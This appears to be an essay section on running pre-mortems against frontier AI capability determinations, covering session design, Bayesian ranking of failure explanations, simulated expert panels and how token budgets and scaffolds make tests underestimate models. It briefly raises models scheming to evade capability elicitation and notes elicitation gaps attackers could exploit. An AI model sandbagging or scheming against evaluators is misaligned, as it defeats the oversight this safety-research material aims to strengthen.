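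People's confidence in an answer also rose with the strength of the reasons they had given for it (a correlation of 0.56 for reasons directly in its favor), but had practically no correlation with the strength of the reasons against it. Koriat and colleagues interpret this to mean that looking for contrary reasons makes people less confident in general, while they still rely on the supporting reasons to decide which answers to trust more. If the same holds for the 20 determinations above, the developer would become less sure of all of them by similar amounts, whether a challenger had found a serious flaw or only a far-fetched one.

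Assessors can check the reasons a pre-mortem produces instead of relying on memory. If a challenger suggests that the evaluators stopped the model too early, someone can look at the logs and run the model for longer. Assessors should regain their confidence in the determination if it survives this check, and lower it much further than general caution would lead them to if it doesn't. Any improvement in accuracy is therefore more likely to come from checking the reasons than from how people feel after listing them.

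If a developer only wants less overconfident assessors, it could try quicker methods than a pre-mortem. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. But *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) found no improvement from either of two training methods, one of which gave people feedback on how over- or underconfident they had been. Koriat and colleagues also mention a program whose benefits did not carry over to questions with different content, which is a problem for assessors who may have practiced on trivia. Calibration training also doesn't teach assessors what to retest.

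### Forecasts by language models

Language models make it easy to compare a pre-mortem with what actually happens, because researchers can ask them hundreds of questions about future events and wait for the outcomes. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, using 38 different prompts. It scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23, only a little better than that.

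A pre-mortem prompt improved the score by 0.008 over simply asking the question, but the gain was not statistically significant in the main analysis. It was significant in a simpler analysis, but only before the researchers corrected for the number of prompts they had tested. They then combined the prompt elements that had looked promising and tested the combinations on six models. Scenario analysis combined with a pre-mortem scored 0.004 worse than the plain question, a difference well within random variation.

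The pre-mortem also did not make the models more cautious. Their forecasts were on average 15.4 percentage points from 50% with the pre-mortem prompt and 13.4 with the plain question, so if anything they became slightly more decisive. The wording may be partly responsible. Judging by a longer prompt that combined several techniques, the pre-mortem prompt seems to have asked the models to imagine both that the event had happened and that it had not. This resembles the one-reason-of-each-kind condition that had so little effect on Koriat and colleagues' volunteers.

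These models were from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Some of the questions also offered little for a pre-mortem to examine. One asked whether a French airport would be warmer on December 15 than on December 8, and it is hard to see how imagining why that forecast failed could improve it. A below-threshold determination, by contrast, comes with documents in which a pre-mortem might find a mistake.

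## How is the exercise run on a capability determination?

In Klein's procedure for projects, the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one new reason each until the list is complete. After the session, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

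*The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service handout based on Klein's 2003 book, sets aside about an hour for the exercise, including three minutes for writing. McDermott, who learned the method from Klein and described it in a 2023 blog post for the research organization MITRE, thinks less than half an hour can be enough.

Participants write alone because people often won't voice their doubts when asked. At a class McDermott attended in 2022, Klein asked for comments on the agenda and nobody offered any. Klein then asked who had silently questioned it, and hands shot up. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would not easily fit on some of the laptops in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. An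 AI evaluator may similarly know of an unreported run in which the model did surprisingly well.

None of the sources cited here reports a full pre-mortem that a developer ran on one of its own determinations. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the earlier edition of the research agenda, observed that structured techniques of this sort were widely used in nuclear safety and aircraft control but not yet in AI risk assessment. An organizer therefore has to adapt Klein's procedure, and the adapted version needs more care than the original because a determination is a claim about a fact.

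### From a briefing to a list of questions

Before the meeting, the organizer writes down the exact determination and the evidence for it. This record contains the wording of the threshold, the model version, the date, and a numbered list of the assumptions that connect the test results to the conclusion. Without a fixed text, the assessors can answer a failure story by changing the claim. For instance, if attackers in a story give the model a search tool, the assessors could reply that their claim covered only the model by itself.

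Challengers should read this text a few days before the meeting, along with some of the raw results. If the lead evaluator presents it at the start of the meeting instead, the challengers will probably pick up the assumptions they are supposed to question.

The organizer then states the harm as a fact, in one plain sentence. In the NWS version, the leader looks into a crystal ball that shows the disaster but not its cause. McDermott recommends being playful about this, which seems wrong for an exercise about mass deaths. As in that version, though, the organizer should not mention the cause, because a hint such as "the attackers retrained the model" would replace the challengers' ideas with the organizer's.

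People who have worked on a project for months may need only two or three minutes to write. Challengers who must find the weak point in a set of documents need longer, perhaps half an hour. Each challenger writes one or more failure stories of a few sentences and hands them in before anyone speaks.

Reading out only new reasons keeps a project meeting moving, but in a capability determination a challenger may drop a story because its plot resembles one the group has already heard, even though a different assumption fails in it. The organizer can recover these stories from the sheets.

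Next, the group matches each story to the numbered assumption that it breaks. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for estimating catastrophic risks from AI, defines a "counterfactual" disaster narrative as one with a pivotal action, such that the catastrophe would not have happened if someone had acted differently. The same condition helps here, where the pivotal action should be something the assessors did or failed to do. A challenger should be able to say, "If they had got assumption 3 right, they would not have put the model below the threshold."

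Some stories won't match any assumption on the list. A few of these will have nothing to do with the assessment, and the organizer can set them aside. In other cases the assessors relied on an assumption they never wrote down, and the organizer should add it to the list. These additions may well be the most valuable result of a session, because the determination depends on claims of completeness that no test result supports.

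The group can then merge stories that rest on the same mistaken assumption, even if their plots differ. Two stories about patient attackers should stay separate if one attributes the error to evaluators stopping their runs early and the other to the threat model's assumption that amateurs give up within a week. Checking the first means running the model for longer, while checking the second means finding out how real amateurs behave.

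Finally, the challengers turn each story into a question that evidence could answer. The table gives examples for an invented determination that a model is below CB-1. That determination is based on a written test and a study in which volunteers with science degrees worked on a harmless substitute task.

| Failure story | Assumption it breaks | Question for the assessors |
|---|---|---|
| The developer kept training the model after the tests, and the released version was better | The evaluators tested the version that the developer released | Which version did they test, and how does the released one score on the same tasks? |
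| The model declined to answer many items, and the graders marked those as failures | A failure on the written test means that the model lacks the knowledge | How many of the failures were refusals? |
| The volunteers went home after an afternoon, but the attackers kept going for months | The volunteers got as much out of the model as attackers would | Were the volunteers still improving when the study ended? |

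"Did the score keep rising when the evaluators doubled the number of attempts?" is a useful question because one answer would support the determination and the other would count against it. "Was the testing good enough?" is a poor question because a challenger can always say no. The challenger and an assessor should agree on what each answer would mean before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise, each can interpret the result as support for their own position.

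Each question needs a date and the name of the person who will answer it. NWS recommends dealing with the two or three most worrying items and scheduling another meeting for the rest. For a determination, it also makes sense to answer any question that takes only ten minutes with the logs, even if it looks minor. NWS has teams review the list every three or four months. A developer should also review it whenever it retrains the model or gives it new tools, since an assumption that was true at release may no longer hold.

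### What exactly should the challengers suppose?

"The project failed" is a clear enough premise for a pre-mortem on a project. But the organizer could describe the failure of a determination in at least three ways, and challengers will write different stories depending on which one they hear.

| Wording | Answers it allows | What challengers are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm occurred | Almost anything, including that the attackers used another company's model, or none | Errors in the assessment, because they can explain the harm without any |
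| Serious harm occurred, and the model contributed materially | Weak tests, the wrong attacker, changes to the model after release, or a threshold set too high | Errors that don't make for much of a disaster story, such as a mistake in grading |
| The determination was false | Errors in the tests, in the grading and in what the assessors inferred from them | A threshold in the wrong place, and anything that changed after the determination |

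If assessors are told only that harm occurred, they can easily answer that the attackers would have managed without AI, and they may be right. This is worth saying once, because a catastrophe would not by itself prove the determination wrong. But a whole session on this wording would probably produce many explanations about the outside world and few about the tests, particularly if assessors blame outside causes as readily as Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer's participants did.

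Adding that the model contributed materially rules out that answer, but the organizer then has to define "materially." If it only means that the model saved the attackers some time, almost any model would qualify and the determination could still be sound. If the organizer uses the threshold's own wording and says that the model "significantly" helped people with basic technical backgrounds, this nearly amounts to saying that the determination was false, and nobody will write that the threshold was too high. The organizer can avoid both problems with a phrase like "the attackers would have failed without it." Modest help can make the difference for one particular group, so challengers can still argue that the model was below the threshold and that the harm happened anyway.

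"The determination was false" is the narrowest of the three. Challengers don't need to invent an attack, so they spend their time on the documents and produce less text that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. But they have to take the threshold as given, and they can't use a story in which someone improves the model a month after release, because the determination would have been true when the developer made it.

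None of the experiments on pre-mortems compared wordings like these, so it is safer to use two of them if there are enough people. The organizer can give half the challengers the wording about the model's contribution and the other half the wording about a false determination, and keep the two groups apart until everyone has handed in their sheets. An organizer with only four or five people could choose one wording based on what the developer changed most recently. The wording about contribution suits a new threshold or threat model better, and the wording about a false determination suits new tests better.

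### Who does the challenging

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend pre-mortems as one part of a longer process. They worked with the cyber inability argument by Goemans and colleagues. They worry that people who build a safety case for their own model are reasoning toward a conclusion they already want, and might, for instance, choose proxy tasks that are less likely to bring out the dangerous ability.

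Their remedy is to let the developer argue for safety as strongly as it can and to have other people argue against it, like a defense lawyer and a prosecutor. The developer first assembles a team with varied backgrounds, which for a cyber case should include security experts, safety engineers and AI specialists. The challenge then comes in three rounds:

1. The team attacks its own argument in regular sessions, using pre-mortems, checklists and automated searches by language models.
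2. Experts from elsewhere in the organization, who did not help build the case, look for further defeaters.
3. Third parties such as evaluation organizations, government agencies or independent researchers do the same.

After each round, the team revises the safety case and records any doubts it can't readily resolve. Barrett and colleagues support outside review with the example of a missile defense system in which external reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no strong bias toward confirming that the system was safe. This is one practitioner's account, but it fits the evidence that people are reluctant to blame their own work.

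The courtroom comparison leaves out the judge. Barrett and colleagues expect the two sides' biases to cancel out or at least largely correct each other, which requires someone neutral to weigh the arguments. If the developer decides for itself when it has dealt with a doubt, the defense is also acting as judge. Revising the argument after every round is also risky, because a good objection may mean that the conclusion is wrong, not just that the argument needs more work.

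For the pre-mortem, they suggest asking "If our safety case failed, what would be the most likely reason why?" This is weaker than Klein's version because "if" leaves the failure uncertain, and asking for the most likely reason encourages people to stop at one. An organizer could easily fix both problems by saying that the safety case has failed and asking for every reason.

They also place the pre-mortem only in the team's own round, but it would be worth repeating in the other two. Team members know about the odd run that nobody wrote up, while outsiders have less to lose by blaming the tests. The outsiders should write their stories before they see the team's list, or they will spend their time improving on it.

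Koller and Lovallo advise against having the chief executive or the project's champion lead the session. At an AI company, that would rule out the head of the evaluation and whoever is pressing for the release, though both can take part. Koller and Lovallo also hold a premortem only after the decision to go ahead, and tell people that it won't change that decision. This makes people more willing to talk, since nobody can accuse them of trying to stop the project. But a capability determination is worth challenging only if it can still change, so the session should come before the developer signs off, even though some people will be more defensive as a result.

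### Adding a checklist

Barrett and colleagues also provide a checklist of 19 questions for finding defeaters, grouped under faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, incompleteness and cognitive biases. Each question comes with an example. The example for circularity is an evaluation that is cited as proof of inability but was designed on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability. The example for equivocation is an argument that uses "uplift" in a stricter sense at the top than further down.

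Few people would think of either of these errors after hearing about a disaster. "Thousands died because the assessors used a word in two senses" could be true, but it is a strange story to write. A checklist is good for catching dull, general errors like these. Challengers writing freely are better at finding errors peculiar to one assessment, such as a grading script that nobody updated, because a list written in advance can't include them.

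The free writing should come before the checklist, because people who have just read its 19 categories will tend to write stories to fit them. The organizer can then go through the checklist and see which categories have no story. Someone should take another look at those, although a missing story doesn't mean that something is wrong there.

Some of the items are too easy to tick off. For example, any developer can say it has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable without learning anything. Barrett and colleagues report experts' concern that safety cases without thorough outside evaluation could become a "box-checking exercise". The organizer could guard against this by requiring a page reference or a log entry for every yes.

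### Two related methods

Intelligence analysts have a similar exercise called "What If?" analysis. It appears in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual for analysts who have to judge adversaries' intentions and capabilities from incomplete and ambiguous information. According to *What If?*, an online summary of the technique, analysts assume that an unlikely event has occurred and work backward to identify the chain of developments that could have led to it. They then derive signposts, which are observable signs that the scenario is starting to come true.

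A "What If?" analysis begins much like a pre-mortem, but it produces signposts to watch for in the world, whereas the challengers in a pre-mortem produce things to check in the assessment. A developer can use both, especially when it can't answer a challenger's question before release. For example, if the question is whether outsiders could get much better performance from the model than the evaluators did, a signpost would be an independent researcher reporting a far higher score on the same proxy tasks. The developer could decide in advance who will look out for such a report.

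The CIA's use of the technique is not evidence that it works. RAND, a research organization, found that US intelligence agencies were strongly promoting structured techniques but had made little effort to assess whether the techniques improved analysis.

Carpenter and colleagues' method aims instead to quantify the risk of catastrophes that have never happened. They modeled it on a US government program that gives insurers a detailed account of a fictional terrorist attack and has them estimate their losses. In their version, an agency writes a narrative of an AI catastrophe, and a separate community of underwriters estimates its probability and the damage. The agency combines these estimates with what it knows from real events, publishes the result, and starts again with a new narrative.

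They also calculate how much an analyst who skips the exercise underestimates the yearly loss from a given risk. If the analyst would have thought of the risk anyway with probability π, the risk occurs λ times a year and each occurrence costs ξ on average, the underestimate is (1 − π)λξ. For a risk with a one in a hundred chance of occurring each year, a cost of $10 billion and a 25% chance that the analyst thinks of it, the underestimate is $75 million a year. This is measured against the underwriters' own estimates, so if they overestimate the risk, the formula includes their error in the analyst's underestimate.

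The separation of roles is the part most useful for a pre-mortem. Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriters who did not write a narrative can approach it skeptically and give it a low probability. They support this with a mathematical model in which they assume that the underwriters' errors get smaller as the imagined calamity gets larger. They add that the process can raise a false alarm if the underwriters are themselves too anxious.

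The challengers who wrote the failure stories should not decide how seriously to take them, because people find an outcome more likely after explaining it. Separating the roles may not be enough, though, because Fischhoff's students overestimated outcomes that they had only read about. It would be safer to give the judges the broken assumption and the question without the story.

### How sessions go wrong

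Vague answers are a common problem. McDermott tells participants to go beyond "budget, time, or management", and the equivalents here would be "elicitation", "the threat model" and "commercial pressure". A challenger could use any of these as the title of a story, but still has to say which test or assumption was at fault.

A session can also fail because of how it is set up. NWS notes that teams often carry out ordinary problem analysis with the subtle message that they should not find any showstoppers. An organizer clearly sends that message by scheduling the pre-mortem for the afternoon before a launch, or by giving the list to someone who has no authority to order another test.

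Klein wrote a paper with two former investors, Sonkin and Johnson, on the misuse of premortems on Wall Street. Gandhi (2021) lists it as an unpublished manuscript from 2019. The three discussed it on a podcast, and the episode page, Capital Allocators' *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, describes the paper as a detailed look at how to run the exercise properly. Like assessors, investors may have a lot at stake in a judgment about something they can't observe directly.

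### Keeping dangerous detail out of the stories

A convincing account of how someone misused a model could help a person who wants to do the same. Carpenter and colleagues publish their narratives as a regular step, and their underwriters need a fairly exact scenario to estimate losses. A pre-mortem doesn't require a loss estimate, so the challengers can be precise about the assessment while leaving the weapon vague. For example, "The evaluators stopped each run after an hour, but the attackers let theirs continue" is specific enough to check and gives an attacker almost no useful information.

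The organizer should therefore announce at the start that stories may not include materials, methods, quantities or real targets. It is usually enough to say that the attackers got past a step the assessors expected to stop them. If a challenger thinks the details of the step matter, a specialist with the right clearance can record them separately.

Some criticisms of the tests are sensitive. Song and colleagues warn that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be risky to share, and a challenger who explains exactly how the evaluators could have drawn more capability out of the model is describing such a method. That explanation belongs in a restricted file, with only a pointer to it in the main record. The main record also needs some protection because it lists where the developer's own experts think the assessment is weakest.

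Restricting the detail makes outside review harder, because third parties can't judge an objection they aren't allowed to read. A developer could give a few outside reviewers access to the restricted file and publish only the questions, the answers and any change to the determination. Readers could then see whether the developer had followed up on its challengers' doubts, without learning how to carry out the attacks the challengers imagined.

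## What could explain the harm, and how likely is each explanation?

Suppose that, a year after a model's release, attackers who used it have caused serious harm. The developer may still have been right to place the model below the threshold. That finding means the model can give only limited help, and people can still misuse limited help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because harm also depends on what attackers do and how vulnerable their targets are. A model below the threshold can therefore contribute to serious harm if the attackers are skilled or lucky.

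Most failure stories about a determination use one of five explanations.

| Explanation | Was the determination false? | What the developer should correct |
|---|---|---|
| The tests missed an ability | Yes, if the ability was enough to reach the threshold | The tests |
| The threat model had the wrong attacker or route | Yes, if the threshold's wording covers the real ones | The threat model |
| The model or its surroundings changed afterwards | Not when the developer made it | The rules for when to reassess |
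| The threshold was too high | No | The threshold |
| The model made no real difference | No | Nothing in the determination |

The determination can be true even if it assumed the wrong kind of attacker. If the attackers turn out to be experts, for example, the model may still give little help to people with basic technical backgrounds.

### Changes after the determination

A determination describes a model on a certain date and under certain conditions. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk over time, argues that a model's risk can change with the data, the computing resources or the way people deploy it.

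If a model loses its safety protections after release, an inability argument still holds, because it already assumes that there are no protections. The exception is when the evaluators counted refusals as failures. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download, warns that comparing such a model with existing tools at release doesn't settle how much harm it could do later, partly because further training can weaken its protections. For an inability argument, further training matters if it adds skill. A new tool from another company also matters if it can do the one step that the model could not.

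Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a partial remedy in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to leave a safety margin when they apply a threshold. The margin should allow for improvements after the assessment and for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability. Ziosi and colleagues say developers often leave no margin. A margin also does little good if the threshold is far too high, because developers measure the margin from the threshold.

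### Thresholds that are too high

A threshold can be too high because the developer set it with a larger disaster in mind. For casualties, OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts in the thousands. Jackson and colleagues report that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the line for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 100 people would cross California's line but fall well short of OpenAI's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also criticizes OpenAI for not explicitly linking its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm, which makes it hard to tell how much harm a model just below a threshold could do.

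Smaller attacks can also add up. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organizations within a month, demanding up to $500,000. Even if every victim had paid the maximum, the total would have been $8.5 million, and it would take about 120 such campaigns to reach California's $1 billion threshold.

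*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates the yearly harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. If a model increased each of these by half, which might not seem like "significant" help, the expected harm would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). A threshold that covers only how much better one attacker does will miss the increase from more attackers and more attempts. In Murray and colleagues' own estimates, AI raised the risk in seven of nine cyberattack scenarios, and all four factors contributed. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

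Whether a threshold is too high is partly a value judgment, so further testing of the model can't settle it. Every threshold allows some harm, so a single disaster caused by a model below the threshold isn't enough to show that it is too high. A challenger who blames the threshold should say how much harm a model could do without reaching it, and why that is too much.

### Harm that the model did not cause

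Some attackers would succeed without AI, so even a correct finding that a model is below the threshold would leave some risk of harm. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year.

The model made a difference if the attackers would have failed without it. Finding their conversations with it would not settle this, because they may have asked only for things they could have looked up. Whether they would have failed depends on what else they could have used. If a rival's model was just as good, they could have switched, so the model made no difference compared with a world that still has the rival's model. It may still have made a large difference compared with the tools of 2021,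 which are OpenAI's baseline.

This leaves a loophole if five companies release equally helpful models, because each can truthfully say that the attackers would have managed without its own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns of a similar problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. The organizer of a pre-mortem should therefore name the baseline when stating the harm. Otherwise, two challengers who agree about everything that happened may give different explanations, with one blaming the threshold and the other saying that the model made no difference.

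### Working back from harm to its cause

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for reasoning from an event back to its possible causes:

P(cause | harm) ∝ P(cause) × P(harm | cause)

A cause's prior probability is how likely it was before anyone heard of the harm. Multiplying this by the probability of harm if that cause is present, then dividing by the sum of these products for all the causes, gives the probability of that cause given the harm. The results for all the causes add up to 100%.

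The inputs in the following example are invented. "Harm" means that attackers who used the model caused serious damage within a year. The example assumes that nothing has changed since the determination and that exactly one of the four possibilities is true. "All sound" means that the tests, the threat model and the threshold were fine, so the attackers either didn't need the model or needed only the modest help the assessors had expected.

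| Possibility | Prior | Yearly chance of harm | Product | Share given harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tests missed the ability | 5% | 2% | 0.100% | 52% |
| Wrong attacker | 10% | 0.5% | 0.050% | 26% |
| Threshold too high | 15% | 0.2% | 0.030% | 15% |
| All sound | 70% | 0.02% | 0.014% | 7% |

A missed ability is the least likely of the four beforehand, but it accounts for about half of the harm because it makes harm much more likely. Once harm has occurred, "all sound" drops from the most likely of the four to the least likely. The determination was still true in more than a fifth of the cases with harm, because a threshold that is too high doesn't make it false.

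If such an attack happened, the developer should raise its probability that the tests missed the ability from 5% to 52%. A pre-mortem only supposes that harm occurred, which is not evidence about the model, so afterward the probability should still be 5%. The developer can use the 52% to decide where to look first, because it is how likely this explanation would be if harm did occur. The chance that the tests missed the ability and that harm follows within the year is only 0.1%.

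The developer's findings can change the 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, after seeing data from a randomized trial on whether language models improve people's laboratory skills, most forecasters slightly lowered their predictions of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The assessors should write down their priors before the session, so that the priors reflect data and not a story they heard there.

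### Changing one input at a time

The shares depend only on the relative sizes of the yearly chances, so the last column would stay the same if all four chances were ten times lower. A developer therefore needs to know only how much likelier each flaw would make a catastrophe, not how likely a catastrophe is. That is still mostly guesswork, and fairly small changes to the guesses can reorder the list.

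| Change to the example | Missed ability | Wrong attacker | Threshold too high | All sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 26% | 15% | 7% |
| Prior for a missed ability is 2%, not 5% (and "all sound" is 73%) | 30% | 37% | 22% | 11% |
| Yearly chance of harm with too high a threshold is 1%, not 0.2% | 32% | 16% | 48% | 4% |
| Yearly chance of harm when all is sound is 0.1%, not 0.02% | 40% | 20% | 12% | 28% |

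Few assessors could confidently choose between 5% and 2% as their prior for a missed ability, yet that choice decides whether the tests or the threat model ranks first. The example also leaves out later changes to the model. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a change that makes the model much more dangerous, a 1% yearly chance of harm if that happens, and "all sound" drops to 60%. Later changes and missed abilities would then tie for first at 34% each. A missed ability has a share of at least 30% in every version, which is a better reason to check for one than its first place in the original table.

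Published estimates suggest that a real disaster would be weaker evidence of a missed ability than the invented example implies. In the example, harm is 100 times as likely if the tests missed the ability as it is if all is sound. The median expert in the biorisk survey raised the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, five times as high, if language models gain several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a rise from 0.15% to 1.0% for epidemics caused by lone attackers, if AI helps more science graduates with both the laboratory work and the planning. With a prior of 5% and a fivefold increase, a real epidemic would raise the probability of a missed ability to only about 21% (0.25 ÷ 1.20).

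Much of this gap probably comes from what counts as harm. The experts' estimates covered epidemics of any human origin, including those whose attackers never used an AI model, while the invented example counts only attackers who used this one. The experts also considered what AI in general can do, not just a single developer's model. By these figures, if challengers hear only that an epidemic occurred, the most likely explanation is that the determination was correct. This is another reason to tell them that the attackers would have failed without the model.

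### Probabilities from simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how likely each doubt about a safety case, or "defeater", is. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasoning, and revise. Their 50 experts were all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds for each of eight defeaters in the cyber inability argument by Goemans and colleagues.

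Seven of the eight doubts came out between 62% and 73%. The highest was that attackers have datasets that undermine the evaluation. The eighth, that models scheme to get around the further training evaluators use to draw out their abilities, came out at 19%.

These figures should carry little weight. Barrett and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times, and the results for each defeater typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points, but a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Changing the simulated experts' roles also seems to add less variety than changing the model. In *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), first-round estimates differed by 2.4 points between roles on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same role. After the experts had seen each other's reasoning, the differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Fifty experts simulated by one model may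 therefore be closer to one independent opinion than to fifty.

Barrett and colleagues compared their panel's forecasts with actual outcomes only on 100 general questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On those questions, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters and gave less extreme answers. A tendency to avoid extreme answers could also explain why the estimates for seven quite different doubts were within 11 points of each other.

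It is also unclear what the percentages refer to. One defeater is that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. This is surely true of some attacks, but it doesn't follow that a given determination is wrong. The panel was judging a template, so it had no particular model's test results to examine. If the eight defeaters were independent and any one of them was enough to defeat the argument, the chance that none of them held would be about 1 in 3,700, and practically no argument of this kind could succeed. Barrett and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because they expect developers to resolve most of the defeaters with more work. They do show that to be 95% sure of one small fragment of the argument, with seven components, a developer would have to be about 99.3% sure of each component.

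Newer simulated panels do better when they have evidence. Lorenz and Fritz, using stronger models than Barrett and colleagues, had panels predict how often AI agents succeed on security benchmarks. The predictions correlated with the actual rates at 0.91 or higher, but they were little better than noise when the researchers withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks. Murray and colleagues compared simulated experts with nine human ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%, and they sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable model. A panel that could read the full test record might give a reasonable prior for a narrow question, such as whether a score would rise with more attempts. A simulated panel is a poor source for the yearly chance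 of harm, which depends heavily on quantities like the number of attackers.

Numbers can also make a weak argument look rigorous. *Defeater Cards* (2026) gives this as a reason to record the rationale for every doubt, including those the developer dismisses. But leaving the numbers out doesn't make an argument stronger. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers criticize Google DeepMind for listing defeaters to its own argument without quantifying the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. Even a rough range, with a reason for it, would have given them a specific claim to dispute.

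### Which explanation to check first

The likeliest explanation is not always the best one to start with, because some checks take much longer than others. Barrett and colleagues suggest dealing first with doubts about the logic of the argument or that would force the developer to restructure it, and then ranking the rest by a score:

score = (probability + impact) ÷ effort

"Impact" is how much confidence in the whole argument would rise if the doubt proved unfounded. A developer can give each of the three terms its own weight. In an example with hypothetical numbers and equal weights, a doubt with a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6 scores 1.38. A second doubt, with a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, scores 0.85, so the team should investigate it after the first.

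Probability and impact should be multiplied rather than added. Adding them would let a doubt that is 90% likely but has no impact outrank one that is 50% likely with an impact of 0.3, if both took the same effort to check. The shares in the invented example already combine how likely each flaw is with how much harm it would lead to. Suppose checking for a missed ability takes four weeks of new tests, while checking the attacker profile takes one week of interviews. The tests would cover 13 percentage points of the harm per week and the interviews 26. The developer should start with the interviews, even though a missed ability is the more likely cause.

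## How can the tests have underestimated the model?

A missed ability is the easiest failure story to write, because the challenger only has to claim that the model has an ability the testers failed to bring out. The claim is hard to refute because a test score is a lower bound on ability. A model that breaks into a practice system clearly has the skill to do so, but one that fails may lack the skill, or it may have run out of time, had the wrong tools or declined to try.

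Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators cannot put an upper bound on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether they have drawn out all of its abilities. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of one kind of software flaw in a benchmark. Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that provides a model's tools and organizes its work. With that scaffold, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

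Taken literally, this argument would rule out every below-threshold determination. But Barnett and Thiergart accept that for misuse, evaluators need to find only the abilities that attackers could find. A model's failure on a test therefore supports a determination only if the evaluators tried harder than any attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations very probably fall short of that standard. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that omits the test conditions as a claim about one testing configuration. A challenger should therefore look for places where the attackers' conditions could have been better than the evaluators'.

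### Budgets and tools

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these caps matter. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

The researchers ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. A model could use between 5 and 30 million tokens on a task, depending on the benchmark, and submit up to 999 answers. They recorded when each run first succeeded, so they could work out what the model would have scored on a smaller budget.

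| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

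The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on the first two benchmarks differed a lot between models. On HealthBench, a budget hundreds of times larger improved the models' scores almost not at all. A challenger who argues that the budget was too small therefore needs evidence from the domain in question.

Cybersecurity tests can underestimate a model by giving it too few tokens. All ten models that AISI tested on 71 capture-the-flag exercises were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average, which almost any attacker could afford. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models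 attacked two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill.

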